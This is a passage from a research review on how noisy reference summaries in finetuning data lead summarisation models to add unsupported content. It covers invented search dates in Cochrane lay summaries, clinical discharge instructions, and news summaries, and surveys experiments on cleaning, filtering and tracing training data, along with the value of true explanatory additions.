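P is a guess that does not depend on the question. With ordinary finetuning, P is the distribution of answers in the unfamiliar examples, just as the best prediction for a missing date is the distribution of dates. The hypothesis is that the finetuned model falls back on P when it gets a new unfamiliar question.

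Kang and colleagues tested this by finetuning two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice datasets that differed only in their unfamiliar examples. Each question had the options A to D. In the first dataset, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, equally often. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards giving all four letters equal probability, and the second towards an even split between B and C.

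They then trained three models on short factual questions from a dataset called TriviaQA.

| Answers in the finetuning data | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Always the correct answer | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | No change in how often it wrote "I don't know" |

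The third model is the closest to the Cochrane case. It was trained on as many examples of "I don't know" as the second, but they were unrelated to what it could answer, so it learned only how often to write the phrase. Similarly, references that happen to omit the currency statement do not teach a model to omit it when the date is missing.

A different training objective can make abstaining worthwhile. Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a reward for its own answers, and gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0. With those rewards, a guess at one of 60 equally likely dates would score −2.92 on average, slightly better than −3 but much worse than 0.

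For question answering, these experiments are strong evidence for the hypothesis, because each comparison changes only how the unfamiliar examples are labelled. None of them used a source text, though, and a fact that a model did not learn in pretraining is missing in a different way from a date that a dataset builder cut from an abstract. The argument about the loss should hold for both, because it assumes only that the model cannot connect the input with the target.

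The main uncertainty is about inputs that are only partly unfamiliar. For example, a shortened Cochrane abstract contains the number of trials but not the search date, so a good summary should state the number and leave out the date. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only wholly unfamiliar examples. They report one related result for longer texts. When their finetuned model described the plots of largely unfamiliar films and books, it gave about as much detail as for familiar ones, but more of it was wrong.

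*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review of software that extracts data from studies, reports a similar problem in medicine. Models finetuned on randomised trials invented typical trial details when given papers about other kinds of study. The review also reports that models without finetuning made up participant numbers, so training pairs can't be the only cause of such errors.

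### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain assumptions a model must make errors of this kind, even if its training text contains none. Their result is about pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text.

They consider facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. Each prompt has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers. The training text contains N examples, and each gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts whose answer appears exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%:

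error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A well-calibrated model gives its more probable outputs about as much total probability as they have in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in a very large training text, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

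Minimising the training loss should keep δ small. If a model gave its more probable outputs too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a constant would lower the loss, and training should make such a simple improvement. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid errors but fit the training text badly, as would a summariser that never wrote a currency statement.

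The worked example fits the theorem's terms quite well, although the theorem does not deal with summarisation. The abstract is the prompt, the date is the answer, and leaving out the currency statement counts as "I don't know". Each abstract appears once and 40% of the references give a date, so the singleton rate (sr) is 0.4. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about sr − sr/(M + 1), apart from a term that shrinks as N grows, where M is the largest number of wrong answers. With 59 wrong dates, this rate is 39.3%, which matches the example's 393 false dates per 1,000 summaries.

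However, the lower bound guarantees nothing for a corpus as small as Cochrane's. With 3,568 training pairs, the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is about 1.4, which makes the bound negative. The bound becomes positive only at roughly 80,000 pairs. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect false dates, but it does not prove that the Cochrane models had to write them. It also counts only false statements as errors, so it excludes a date that is correct by chance, even though the source does not support it.

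Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of the argument, without prompts or the option to answer "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear several times or follow a rule, such as arithmetic. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues distinguish one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, from recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not. The wording of a currency statement is a recurring pattern but its date is a one-off detail, which would explain why the Cochrane models wrote the sentence fluently and got the date wrong.

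### New facts and forgotten facts

Other research examines what happens when a model does learn facts it could not recall before finetuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) finetuned Google's PaLM 2-S model on factual questions, with no source text. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer across ten different prompts, with one greedy and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the finetuning data.

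The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and it had become worse at answering other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

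K and U are the shares of the finetuning set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Learning unknown facts that make up half of the set would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. The effect was larger for a model finetuned only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

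Gekhman and colleagues measured whether a model could still answer questions about facts it had learned in pretraining. Inventing a search date is a different failure, because the Cochrane models had no correct date to forget. They also trained for only one epoch. Every question in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment called for an answer, so accuracy did not measure whether the model had learned to volunteer facts it should have left out. The results at early stopping therefore don't show that unsupported dates in references are harmless.

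Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the damage. *PRISM* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which finetuning pushes models to reproduce answers confidently beyond what they reliably know. If that were the whole cause, the subject of the new facts should matter little. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this with invented places. They taught a small Qwen model which country each place was in, then checked how many real facts it had forgotten. The four sets of place names ranged from combinations of parts of real names, such as "Bergadena", to random identifiers.

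| Names of 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Drop in accuracy on real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented places, the drop was 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so neither the habit of answering nor a lack of storage space explains the difference. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the weight change also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similarly the model represents the two names.

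This is good evidence about forgetting, but it does not count against the blind-guess hypothesis, because Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before finetuning. Kang and colleagues studied questions that the model could not answer in the first place, and questions about the search dates are of this kind.

The distinction also affects which repairs might work. Kaplan and colleagues found that updating only a model's attention layers, the parts that move information between tokens, let it learn the question format but almost none of the new facts. Its accuracy on real facts stayed at 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary finetuning. The currency statement is more like a format than a fact, so a summariser trained this way might still learn to write it, though this is speculation because the study did not test summarisation.

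*Stick to What You Know* (2026) is closer to the problem of missing dates because it deals with what finetuning answers require a model to know. Rewriting the answers to fit what the model already knew reduced hallucinations in Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. The models also became better at declining questions they could not answer, but they gave fewer facts and sometimes declined questions they could have answered. FLAME, an earlier method that only has the model write its own training answers, did not make it more factual than ordinary finetuning did. For a summariser, the equivalent would be to fit each reference to its source rather than to the model's knowledge, because a large model might remember a review's search date from pretraining and give it correctly when the source does not contain it.

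## Experiments on whether noisy references cause hallucination

The training loss is a reason to expect that models will learn to add information when their references do, but it doesn't show how much hallucination this causes in practice. Bannur and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment tested the idea by changing the source, while most of the experiments below change the references. Comparing models across datasets is simpler but gives weaker evidence. If the idea is right, models trained on noisier references should hallucinate more.

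### Noise in the references and in the outputs

Flores and Cohan finetuned BART on each of their five datasets and checked its outputs for unsupported entities, as they had done for the references.

| Dataset | References with an unsupported entity | Finetuned BART outputs with one |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 14% | 17.0% |
| Cochrane | 68% | 69.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 74% | 68.1% |
| MedEasi | 80% | 35.7% |
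| XSum | 83% | 76.9% |

The two rates are almost equal for Cochrane, and BART hallucinated least on ASSET, which has the cleanest references. But the overall link between noisy references and hallucination depends heavily on ASSET. Among the other four datasets, noisier references do not go with more hallucination, because MedEasi has very noisy references but BART hallucinated fairly little on it. This may be because some of MedEasi's noise, such as a reference that belongs to a different sentence, has no pattern for a model to learn.

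The match between the reference and output rates for Cochrane is also less convincing than it looks. The BART model had already been trained on XSum, which may account for some of the added details. The same entity software was also used on both references and outputs, and it wrongly flags lay synonyms in both, which pushes the two rates closer together.

Human ratings of news summaries avoid the problem with the software. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), annotators rated the faithfulness of references and model summaries, and the best possible average was 1.

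| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| References | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Brio, a finetuned model | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| A 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model with five examples in its prompt | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Brio was less faithful on XSum, where the references are noisier, but it was more faithful than the references on both datasets. The prompted model was also less faithful on XSum, although it had not been finetuned on XSum's references, so finetuning on noisy references cannot explain the whole gap between the two datasets. The prompted model may have imitated its five examples, which came from the training set, or compressing an article into one sentence without adding anything may be harder.

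In dialogue, models can give unsupported replies more often than the people whose replies they were trained on. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) studied three datasets in which a person replies in a conversation and has a passage of text to draw on. Two linguists labelled 200 human replies from each dataset and 200 replies from each of three finetuned models. The models were GPT-2, a general language model; DoHA, which is based on BART and has a separate mechanism for reading the passage; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with control tokens that steer it towards supported replies. The table gives the share of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported.

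| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

With 200 replies on each side, the margin of error for a difference is about nine percentage points. GPT-2's increases of 15 to 19 points exceed this, as does DoHA's increase on TopicalChat, but DoHA's other two increases could be due to chance. Although CTRL's rate on Wizard of Wikipedia was low, the linguists labelled 42% of its replies there as supported but uncooperative, mostly because they copied large parts of the passage without answering the other speaker.

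GPT-2's hallucinations also differed in kind from those in the human replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 20% of human replies were entirely unsupported and 42% mixed supported and unsupported content, compared with 66% and 15% of GPT-2's replies. People usually added an opinion or a personal story to something from the passage, while GPT-2 often seems not to have used the passage at all.

If a model only reproduced the mix of replies in its training data, its hallucination rate would match the human one, so something else must contribute to the increase. Dziri and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including random sampling of tokens and biases from pretraining. Another is exposure bias, a side effect of teacher forcing. In use, the model continues from its own text, so one unsupported word can lead to more. They did not test any of these causes separately.

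### The same task with noisier and cleaner references

Cao and colleagues varied the noise in the training data while keeping the task fixed. They divided XSum's training pairs into about 50,000 clean ones, in which every entity in the reference also appears in the article, and about 150,000 potentially noisy ones. They then trained BART separately on 50,000 clean pairs, 50,000 noisy pairs, mixtures of the two totalling 50,000 pairs, and 100,000 noisy pairs. They tested every version on the official XSum test set and repeated the experiment with PEGASUS.

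As the share of noisy pairs in the training set rose, the models wrote fewer factual entities, according to a classifier that Cao and colleagues had built for this purpose. The training set stayed the same size, so the number of examples did not cause the change.

The models trained on noisier pairs nevertheless scored higher on ROUGE, probably because the test references are noisy too, and a model that has learned to add names and places will sometimes add the same ones as the reference. The BART model trained on 50,000 noisy pairs wrote 7,358 entities that were missing from the article but that the classifier judged true. Of these, 50.5% also appeared in the reference, compared with 12.7% of the entities that the classifier judged false. A developer who chose between these models by ROUGE would therefore choose one that hallucinates more.

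This is good evidence that training pairs affect hallucination, but it has two weaknesses. The classifier estimates whether an entity is true, so a correct addition that the article does not support counts in the model's favour. The clean pairs also differ from the noisy ones in more than noise, because a reference with few entities is more likely to pass the filter. The model trained on clean pairs may therefore have learned to write plainer sentences with fewer names to get wrong.

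Several other comparisons had similar results but share the selection problem. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, removed article-headline pairs in which the article did not entail the headline. The retrained model wrote more truthful headlines in both automatic and manual evaluations, with no clear difference in ROUGE. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes a similar filter for XSum. For test articles whose references had only supported entities, an entity accuracy score rose from 63.0 to 66.0. Xiao and Carenini found that models trained on filtered datasets always produced a larger share of supported entities than models trained on the original datasets. The gains were largest on XSum and arXiv, where the references had the most unsupported entities.

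The closest test on the Cochrane corpus is a pair of runs by Flores and Cohan. Deleting reference sentences with unsupported entities reduced the share of outputs with a hallucination from 69.3% to 42.1% and kept almost all the training pairs. Deleting whole pairs reduced it to 37.1% but left only 245 pairs. The model trained after sentence deletion still wrote false dates for the amnioinfusion review, so the filter probably left some currency statements in the references. A stricter test would remove every currency statement and nothing else, then count the dates in the outputs.

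Editing the references avoids the problem of selection, because the sources stay the same. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers correct conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers edited 85% of the replies that draw on the passage (21,447 replies), which raised the share of faithful replies from 21% to 94%. Models trained on the edited conversations were significantly more faithful. However, besides correcting unsupported content, the workers replaced vague replies such as "That's nice" and had the speaker admit not knowing when the passage did not answer a question. The training data therefore included examples of how to respond when information is missing, which Cochrane references do not provide.

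### Planting errors and tracing them back

In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) deliberately added errors to XSum. Where both the article and the reference mentioned England, they changed "England" to "China" in about half of the references, chosen at random. They made three similar changes, such as replacing "Wales" with "Scotland". After training on this data, BART made the same substitutions in summaries of new articles. For example, a summary might say that China reached the quarter-finals when the article said England did.

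A model trained on the original data would have no reason to make these particular mistakes, so the planted references must have caused them. Each substitution affected only 0.4% to 1.2% of all training pairs, but about half of the references that should have mentioned England had China instead. Whether a model learns a given kind of statement probably depends on how often it appears in similar references, and its share of the whole dataset may be a poor guide to that. The experiment is not an exact parallel to the Cochrane case, because the planted errors contradict their articles, while a search date is only absent from its source.

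Ladhak and colleagues then tried to work backwards from the mistakes to the references that had caused them:

1. They took five outputs with the same planted error and corrected each one, changing as little as possible.
2. They made two copies of the model and trained one for a few steps on the false outputs and the other on the corrected ones.
3. They measured the loss of both copies on every training pair and calculated a score for each pair.
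4. They trained a classifier on the 500 pairs with the highest scores and the 500 with the lowest, then used it to rank all the pairs.

The score is:

score = loss after training on the corrected outputs − loss after training on the false outputs

A high score means that correcting the mistake makes the reference harder to predict, which suggests that the model learned the mistake from that reference. The method ranked nearly all the planted pairs at the top, with a mean average precision of 93% (100% would be a perfect ranking). BM25, a standard tool that searches for pairs with similar words, reached 13%. TracIn, an established method that compares the gradients of training examples, reached 3%.

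Ladhak and colleagues' more useful test used real noise. They trained BART on summaries from the New York Times and found that 18% of its outputs named a person who was not in the article. They corrected 20 of these outputs, traced the errors back to the training data, removed the highest-ranked training pairs and retrained the model.

| Training pairs removed | Number removed | Outputs naming a person who is not in the article |
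|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.1% |
| Pairs whose reference names such a person, found by entity software | 23,000 | 7.1% |
| Ranked highest by the new method | 20,000 | 11.9% |
| Ranked highest by the new method | 50,000 | 5.2% |
| Ranked highest by BM25 | 50,000 | 14.8% |
| Ranked highest by TracIn | 50,000 | 17.9% |

In the last row, removing 50,000 pairs chosen by TracIn made almost no difference, so the reductions in the other rows do not come simply from training on less data. The pairs whose removal made a difference were largely those with the same kind of unsupported content as the outputs.

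Ladhak and colleagues also tested the method on short restaurant descriptions written from structured data, where removing the traced pairs cut the rate of errors in meaning from 6.1% to 2.8%. They acknowledge that the method assumes the errors come from noise in the dataset and may help less with a carefully curated one.

### One hundred discharge instructions, cleaned by hand

The most relevant medical experiment is by Hegselmann and colleagues, who removed or replaced the 286 items their annotators had marked in 100 sets of discharge instructions. They finetuned one copy of Meta's open model Llama 2 70B on the original instructions and another on the cleaned ones. They also gave GPT-4 five original examples, five cleaned examples or none. Each version then summarised the same 20 hospital stays, and the two medical students labelled the 100 summaries in shuffled order so they could not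 tell which model wrote each one.

| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Total in 20 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 original, for finetuning | 2.60 | 52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 cleaned, for finetuning | 1.55 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original, in the prompt | 0.70 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned, in the prompt | 0.40 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 9 |

The Llama model trained on the original instructions wrote 2.60 unsupported or contradicted items per summary, close to the 2.86 in the instructions. A second model, trained on the cleaned instructions, wrote 40% fewer. Average summary length barely changed (98 words compared with 96), and the summaries left out about as many key facts, so the second model did not avoid errors by writing less. The largest reductions were in unsupported conditions, from 16 to 7, and unsupported medications, from 9 to 1. In one synthetic case,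 the first model's summary included an instruction to take 1000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day, although the source gave no dose. The second model's summary did not mention a dose, but both summaries wrongly included an instruction to continue antibiotics at home.

This design is better than filtering because both models trained on the same 100 hospital stays. But 20 summaries per model is a small sample, and the number of errors varied widely across summaries. Treating the two sets of outputs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 2.5 for the reduction of 1.05. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both models summarised the same stays. The experiment suggests that the references probably do have an effect, especially given the news results, but it gives only a rough idea of the effect's size.

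The GPT-4 results are weaker evidence still, because the totals differ by only a few items. The original examples may have made GPT-4 slightly less faithful than it was with no examples, while the cleaned ones seem to have made little difference. GPT-4's weights did not change in this test, so any effect would come from imitating the examples in the prompt.

### Finetuned models compared with prompted ones

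Newer models can summarise reasonably well without finetuning on references, which raises the question of whether such finetuning makes them less faithful. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) studied the same task, writing discharge instructions from a short account of the hospital stay. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, before and after finetuning on discharge instructions written by clinicians. Two clinicians marked the errors in each summary without knowing which model had written it, and settled their disagreements.

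| Type of error | Prompted | Finetuned |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 |
| Other unsupported content | 10 | 16 |
| Contradiction of the source | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 29 | 57 |

The paper does not state how many summaries the clinicians read, but it was probably 20 per model. Its benchmark has 20 hospital stays, and all the average quality ratings are consistent with two people each rating 20 summaries. If so, the rate rose from 1.45 to 2.85 per summary, almost exactly the 2.86 that Hegselmann and colleagues found in doctors' instructions. The match is this close partly by luck, since different people did the annotation, but a model that learned to imitate its references should end up near their rate.

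The types of error support the same explanation. Unsupported items rose from 21 to 50, while contradictions stayed about the same. If finetuning had simply made the model worse at reading, contradictions should have risen too. The clinicians also found the finetuned model's summaries more fluent and coherent, so a reader might well trust them more even though they were less faithful.

Seethakantha and colleagues did not finetune the model on cleaned references, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of noise from other effects of finetuning. Hegselmann and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this problem, although it used an older model. Given both studies, clinicians' unsupported statements probably caused much of the increase.

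An experiment on scientific articles had a different result. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on biomedical articles and their abstracts. They then compared its summaries of 500 other articles with those the model wrote before finetuning, when prompted zero-shot. They scored both sets with the four metrics they had used on 10,000 author-written abstracts.

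| Metric | Author-written abstracts | Zero-shot | Finetuned on 1,000 random pairs | Finetuned on 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.622 | 0.735 | 0.812 | 0.825 |
| SummaC | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.377 | 0.382 |
| G-Eval | 0.902 | 0.822 | 0.831 | 0.845 |
| FineSurE | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

Finetuning improved three of the four scores. On AlignScore and FineSurE, the finetuned model scored higher than the authors' abstracts, so by these measures it did not reproduce their noise. Its SummaC score fell to about that of the abstracts. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues suggest that zero-shot summaries make general claims that are easy to verify, while finetuned models, like authors, write more specific statements, which are harder for SummaC to classify as supported. That is plausible, but the SummaC score could also have fallen because some of the specific statements lack support.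 Without human checking, we cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right.

The difference in starting models probably explains part of the disagreement with the hospital study. Qwen2.5-3B was a base model, with no training in following instructions, and it seems to have handled the task badly before finetuning. FineSurE gave a valid result for only 77% of its zero-shot summaries, compared with 94% after finetuning on 1,000 pairs. Adding one or two examples to the prompt made all four scores worse. Finetuning had to teach this model how to summarise an article, and that benefit could outweigh the harm from unsupported statements. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already write summaries, so it had less to gain from finetuning.

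The references also differ, since a paper's full text probably supports most of its abstract, whereas the short account of a hospital stay leaves out much of what the doctor tells the patient. Some evidence suggests that noise matters for abstracts too. A model trained on the 1,000 abstracts with the highest AlignScores scored 0.850, compared with 0.812 for one trained on random abstracts, though the comparison favours the first model because the same metric was used to select its training data and to score the results.

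How errors were measured may also explain some of the difference. Clinicians counted each unsupported procedure or drug, while an automatic score for a whole summary might barely change when one such detail appears. The automatic metrics also agreed poorly with one another on the authors' abstracts. Nobody has varied the starting model, the references and the measurement separately, so it is unclear which matters most. It would be useful to finetune the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same references and have people count the errors.

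### Errors that remain with cleaner references

Cleaner references reduced hallucination in most of these experiments but never eliminated it. Llama 2 still made 31 errors, down from 52, after Hegselmann and colleagues cleaned its training data. In the New York Times experiment, 7.1% of outputs still named an unsupported person after all pairs in which the software had found one were removed. Some of the remaining hallucination probably comes from noise that the cleaning missed. Ladhak and colleagues found that the software sometimes failed to recognise a name, and the two medical students often disagreed about what to mark.

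The choice of model also matters. When Cao and colleagues trained both of their models on 50,000 clean XSum pairs, their classifier labeled 92% of BART's entities true but only 85% of PEGASUS's. They suggest that PEGASUS may add more unsupported information because it was pretrained on much more text. Models also hallucinate without finetuning on noisy references. A very small version of GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, received faithfulness ratings of only 0.29 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum when prompted zero-shot. In the hospital study by Seethakantha and colleagues, clinicians found 36 errors in GPT-5's summaries and 29 in the prompted Llama model's.

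A model can also learn a fact from a training pair whose article supports it, then add it to a summary of an article that does not. Xiao and Carenini describe a PEGASUS summary that names Ivan Watson, although the source article, about Americans in Yemen, does not mention him. Watson is a CNN correspondent whom other training articles connect with Yemen, so the model probably learned his name from those. Removing unsupported statements from the references would not necessarily prevent this error, since the articles may have supported his name in every reference where it appeared.

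Cao and colleagues looked for the same effect in true but unsupported entities that BART added to XSum summaries. They trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail to fill in a missing entity, given the article and the rest of the summary. Many of BART's additions were probable under the XSum model but very improbable under the CNN/DailyMail model. The entities with the largest difference appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples, but only 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN/DailyMail examples. This suggests that BART learned some of the facts it added during finetuning, as well as the tendency to add them.

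The references seem to affect contradictions less than they affect unsupported additions. In Hegselmann and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model trained on the original instructions contradicted the source three times in 20 summaries, and the one trained on cleaned instructions did so four times. These numbers are small, but they fit the later hospital study, where finetuning on clinicians' references left contradictions almost unchanged. Errors that come from misreading the source may need a different remedy from additions learned in training.

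## Unsupported additions that are true or useful, and how scoring treats them

Writers often have a good reason for adding unsupported content, though researchers who clean references usually treat it as a defect. A filter that removed every unsupported statement from the bed rest summary would remove the search date, but it would also remove the definition of very preterm birth, which many pregnant readers need.

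### Explanations for lay readers

In *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2022) argue that writing for lay readers includes a distinct task, which they call background explanation, of adding definitions, motivation or examples that the source may not contain. They cite psychological studies in which supplying missing background helped readers understand a text, especially those who knew little about the subject.

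Their dataset, CELLS, pairs 62,886 biomedical abstracts with lay summaries from 12 journals, including Cochrane's. From it they extracted 47,157 shorter pairs in which the summary seemed to contain background explanations. Two annotators checked 250 of these and found outside information in 62.8%. Of the passages with outside information, 76.4% gave a motivation for the research, 38.2% a definition and 10.8% an example. An algorithm had picked out passages with sentences that did not match the abstract, so the 62.8% is not an estimate for lay summaries generally.

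A longer source would not remove the need for explanations. *Enhancing Biomedical Lay Summarisation with External Knowledge Graphs* (2023) makes a similar argument about summaries from the journal eLife, where the source is the full article. The summary needs more background and less jargon than the article because it is written for lay readers rather than specialists.

*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) counted the explanations in 200 Cochrane summaries from CELLS. Annotators with degrees in biomedical sciences classed each of the 2,740 sentences as either a simplification of something in the abstract or an explanation that adds new content. They classed 1,213 (44%) as explanations and found no corresponding sentence in the abstract for 796 of these. Those 796 are 29% of all the sentences, close to the average of 28% without a match in MultiCochrane.

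| Function of the sentence | Explanations | Simplifications |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 533 | 329 |
| Definition | 82 | 44 |
| Example | 10 | 3 |
| Method or result | 512 | 1,107 |
| Other | 76 | 44 |

Background, definitions and examples make up about half of the explanations. Another 42% are about the review's methods or results, which general knowledge could not supply. Some of these, but at most 417, have a corresponding sentence in the abstract, so at least 95 do not. One example without a corresponding sentence is the statement that the women in the bed rest trials were 17 to 33 weeks pregnant.

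The counts are approximate because the annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were explanations (a kappa of 0.43). You and Guo also chose the 200 most readable summaries, which may contain more explanation than most. Because the same authors wrote the summaries and the abstracts, You and Guo assumed that everything in the summaries was true, but the blunt needle summary gives a wrong confidence interval.

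Additions by a model are riskier. In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had three language models summarise 115 abstracts of randomised trials in plain language, without giving them example summaries. Two medical students marked what the models had added and judged whether it was correct. Many additions were correct and helpful. For example, GPT-4 explained whiplash as an injury that happens when the head jerks hard, and Llama 2 replaced "third molars" with "wisdom teeth". But GPT-4 also suggested a morphine injection for "granny or grandpa", which an annotator rejected as bad advice.

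| Model | False additions | Summaries with at least one | Reading level compared with the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 8 | 7.0% | 0.6 grades harder |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 31.3% | 2.9 grades easier |
| Llama 2 | 57 | 38.3% | 2.9 grades easier |

Alpaca made few false additions largely because it copied much of the abstract, so its summaries were no easier to read. All three models are several generations old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But a model that explains more still has more chances to be wrong, so the trade-off between readability and accuracy may well remain.

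How much an explanation helps also depends on the reader. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, each with about 200 people reading summaries of research papers at three levels of complexity. The plainest summaries were generally best for people who knew little about the topic. People who knew more got no such benefit and were more likely to skip parts of the plainest versions, most often the part about a study's limitations. They skipped parts even in the third experiment, where the summaries explained details instead of leaving them out.

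### True additions in news summaries

Cao and colleagues similarly conclude from news summaries that researchers should not treat all hallucinations as equally bad. In one example, a BBC article refers to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gives neither his first name nor his office, but both are correct and help a reader who has not followed European politics.

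Researchers looked up the unsupported entities in 800 of BART's XSum summaries. Of the 2,838 entities in these summaries, 862 were unsupported. About half of those (441) were true, and the other 421 were either false or impossible to confirm online.

A reader with only the article and the summary cannot tell a fact the model recalled from a guess. They can look up Juncker's office in a few seconds, but only if they know it needs checking. To check a search date, they would have to find the original review, which is the work a summary should save them.

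The difference is also hard to detect automatically. Cao and colleagues built a classifier that uses an entity's probability with and without the article, and whether the entity appears in the article. When sorting entities into supported, true but unsupported, and false, it recognised 56% of the false ones, and only 61% of the entities it classed as true but unsupported belonged in that class.

A true addition can also teach a model something that later becomes false. One summary in CELLS begins, "Only 4 years have passed since the Zika virus outbreak in Brazil". This was reasonable at the time, but a model that learned to open summaries of Zika research this way would soon be wrong, for much the same reason that it cannot guess a search date.

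### Inference in clinical notes

Doctors add unstated information to their notes for a different reason. A SOAP note records what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the doctor's assessment and the plan. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), from the company Augnito, argue that writing such a note requires interpretation, and that an evaluator who accepts only what someone said aloud will penalise notes that reflect good medical practice.

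In their example, a man has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, often without food. His doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers but never says "peptic ulcer disease", which the note lists as a diagnosis. A literal evaluator would call this a hallucination, but a clinician would probably accept it as a working diagnosis.

Vachhani and colleagues used language models to write notes from 100 consultations, then had a language model judge each claim in two ways. The literal judge rejected anything not explicitly stated in the transcript. The second judge also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences a trained clinician would make. It still had to reject a specific drug, dose or duration with no equivalent in the transcript, any unmentioned test or procedure, and any diagnosis that did not follow from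 the symptoms. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% according to the literal judge, 9.1% according to the second judge and 10.4% according to human annotators.

These results show how much a hallucination rate can depend on the definition of support. They are weaker evidence that the second judge is right, because two evaluators can have the same average and still disagree about which claims are false. The second judge also had access to medical reference databases, so the new instructions may not explain the whole difference.

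Some of the inferences it accepted are also doubtful. The note about the man with stomach pain includes a plan to consider referring him to a specialist if his symptoms persist. Vachhani and colleagues count this as supported because it is standard care. But the doctor never mentioned a referral, and a medical record should give the plan the doctor made. Someone reading the note later would assume the doctor had considered one.

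The same note gives the man's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years. The transcript doesn't give his age, and he says he smoked for about 15 years, which equals 15 pack-years only if he smoked a pack a day. The age may have come from his chart, in which case it is another true statement whose source is missing.

### General knowledge and facts about the document

One way to settle such cases is to separate general knowledge from facts about a particular patient, study or document, as Hegselmann and colleagues did when labelling discharge instructions. Their annotators accepted "Please take your medications as prescribed" and advice to contact a doctor if symptoms got worse, but not a follow-up appointment or dose that was missing from the account of the hospital stay.

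The rule works well for some additions and less well for others:

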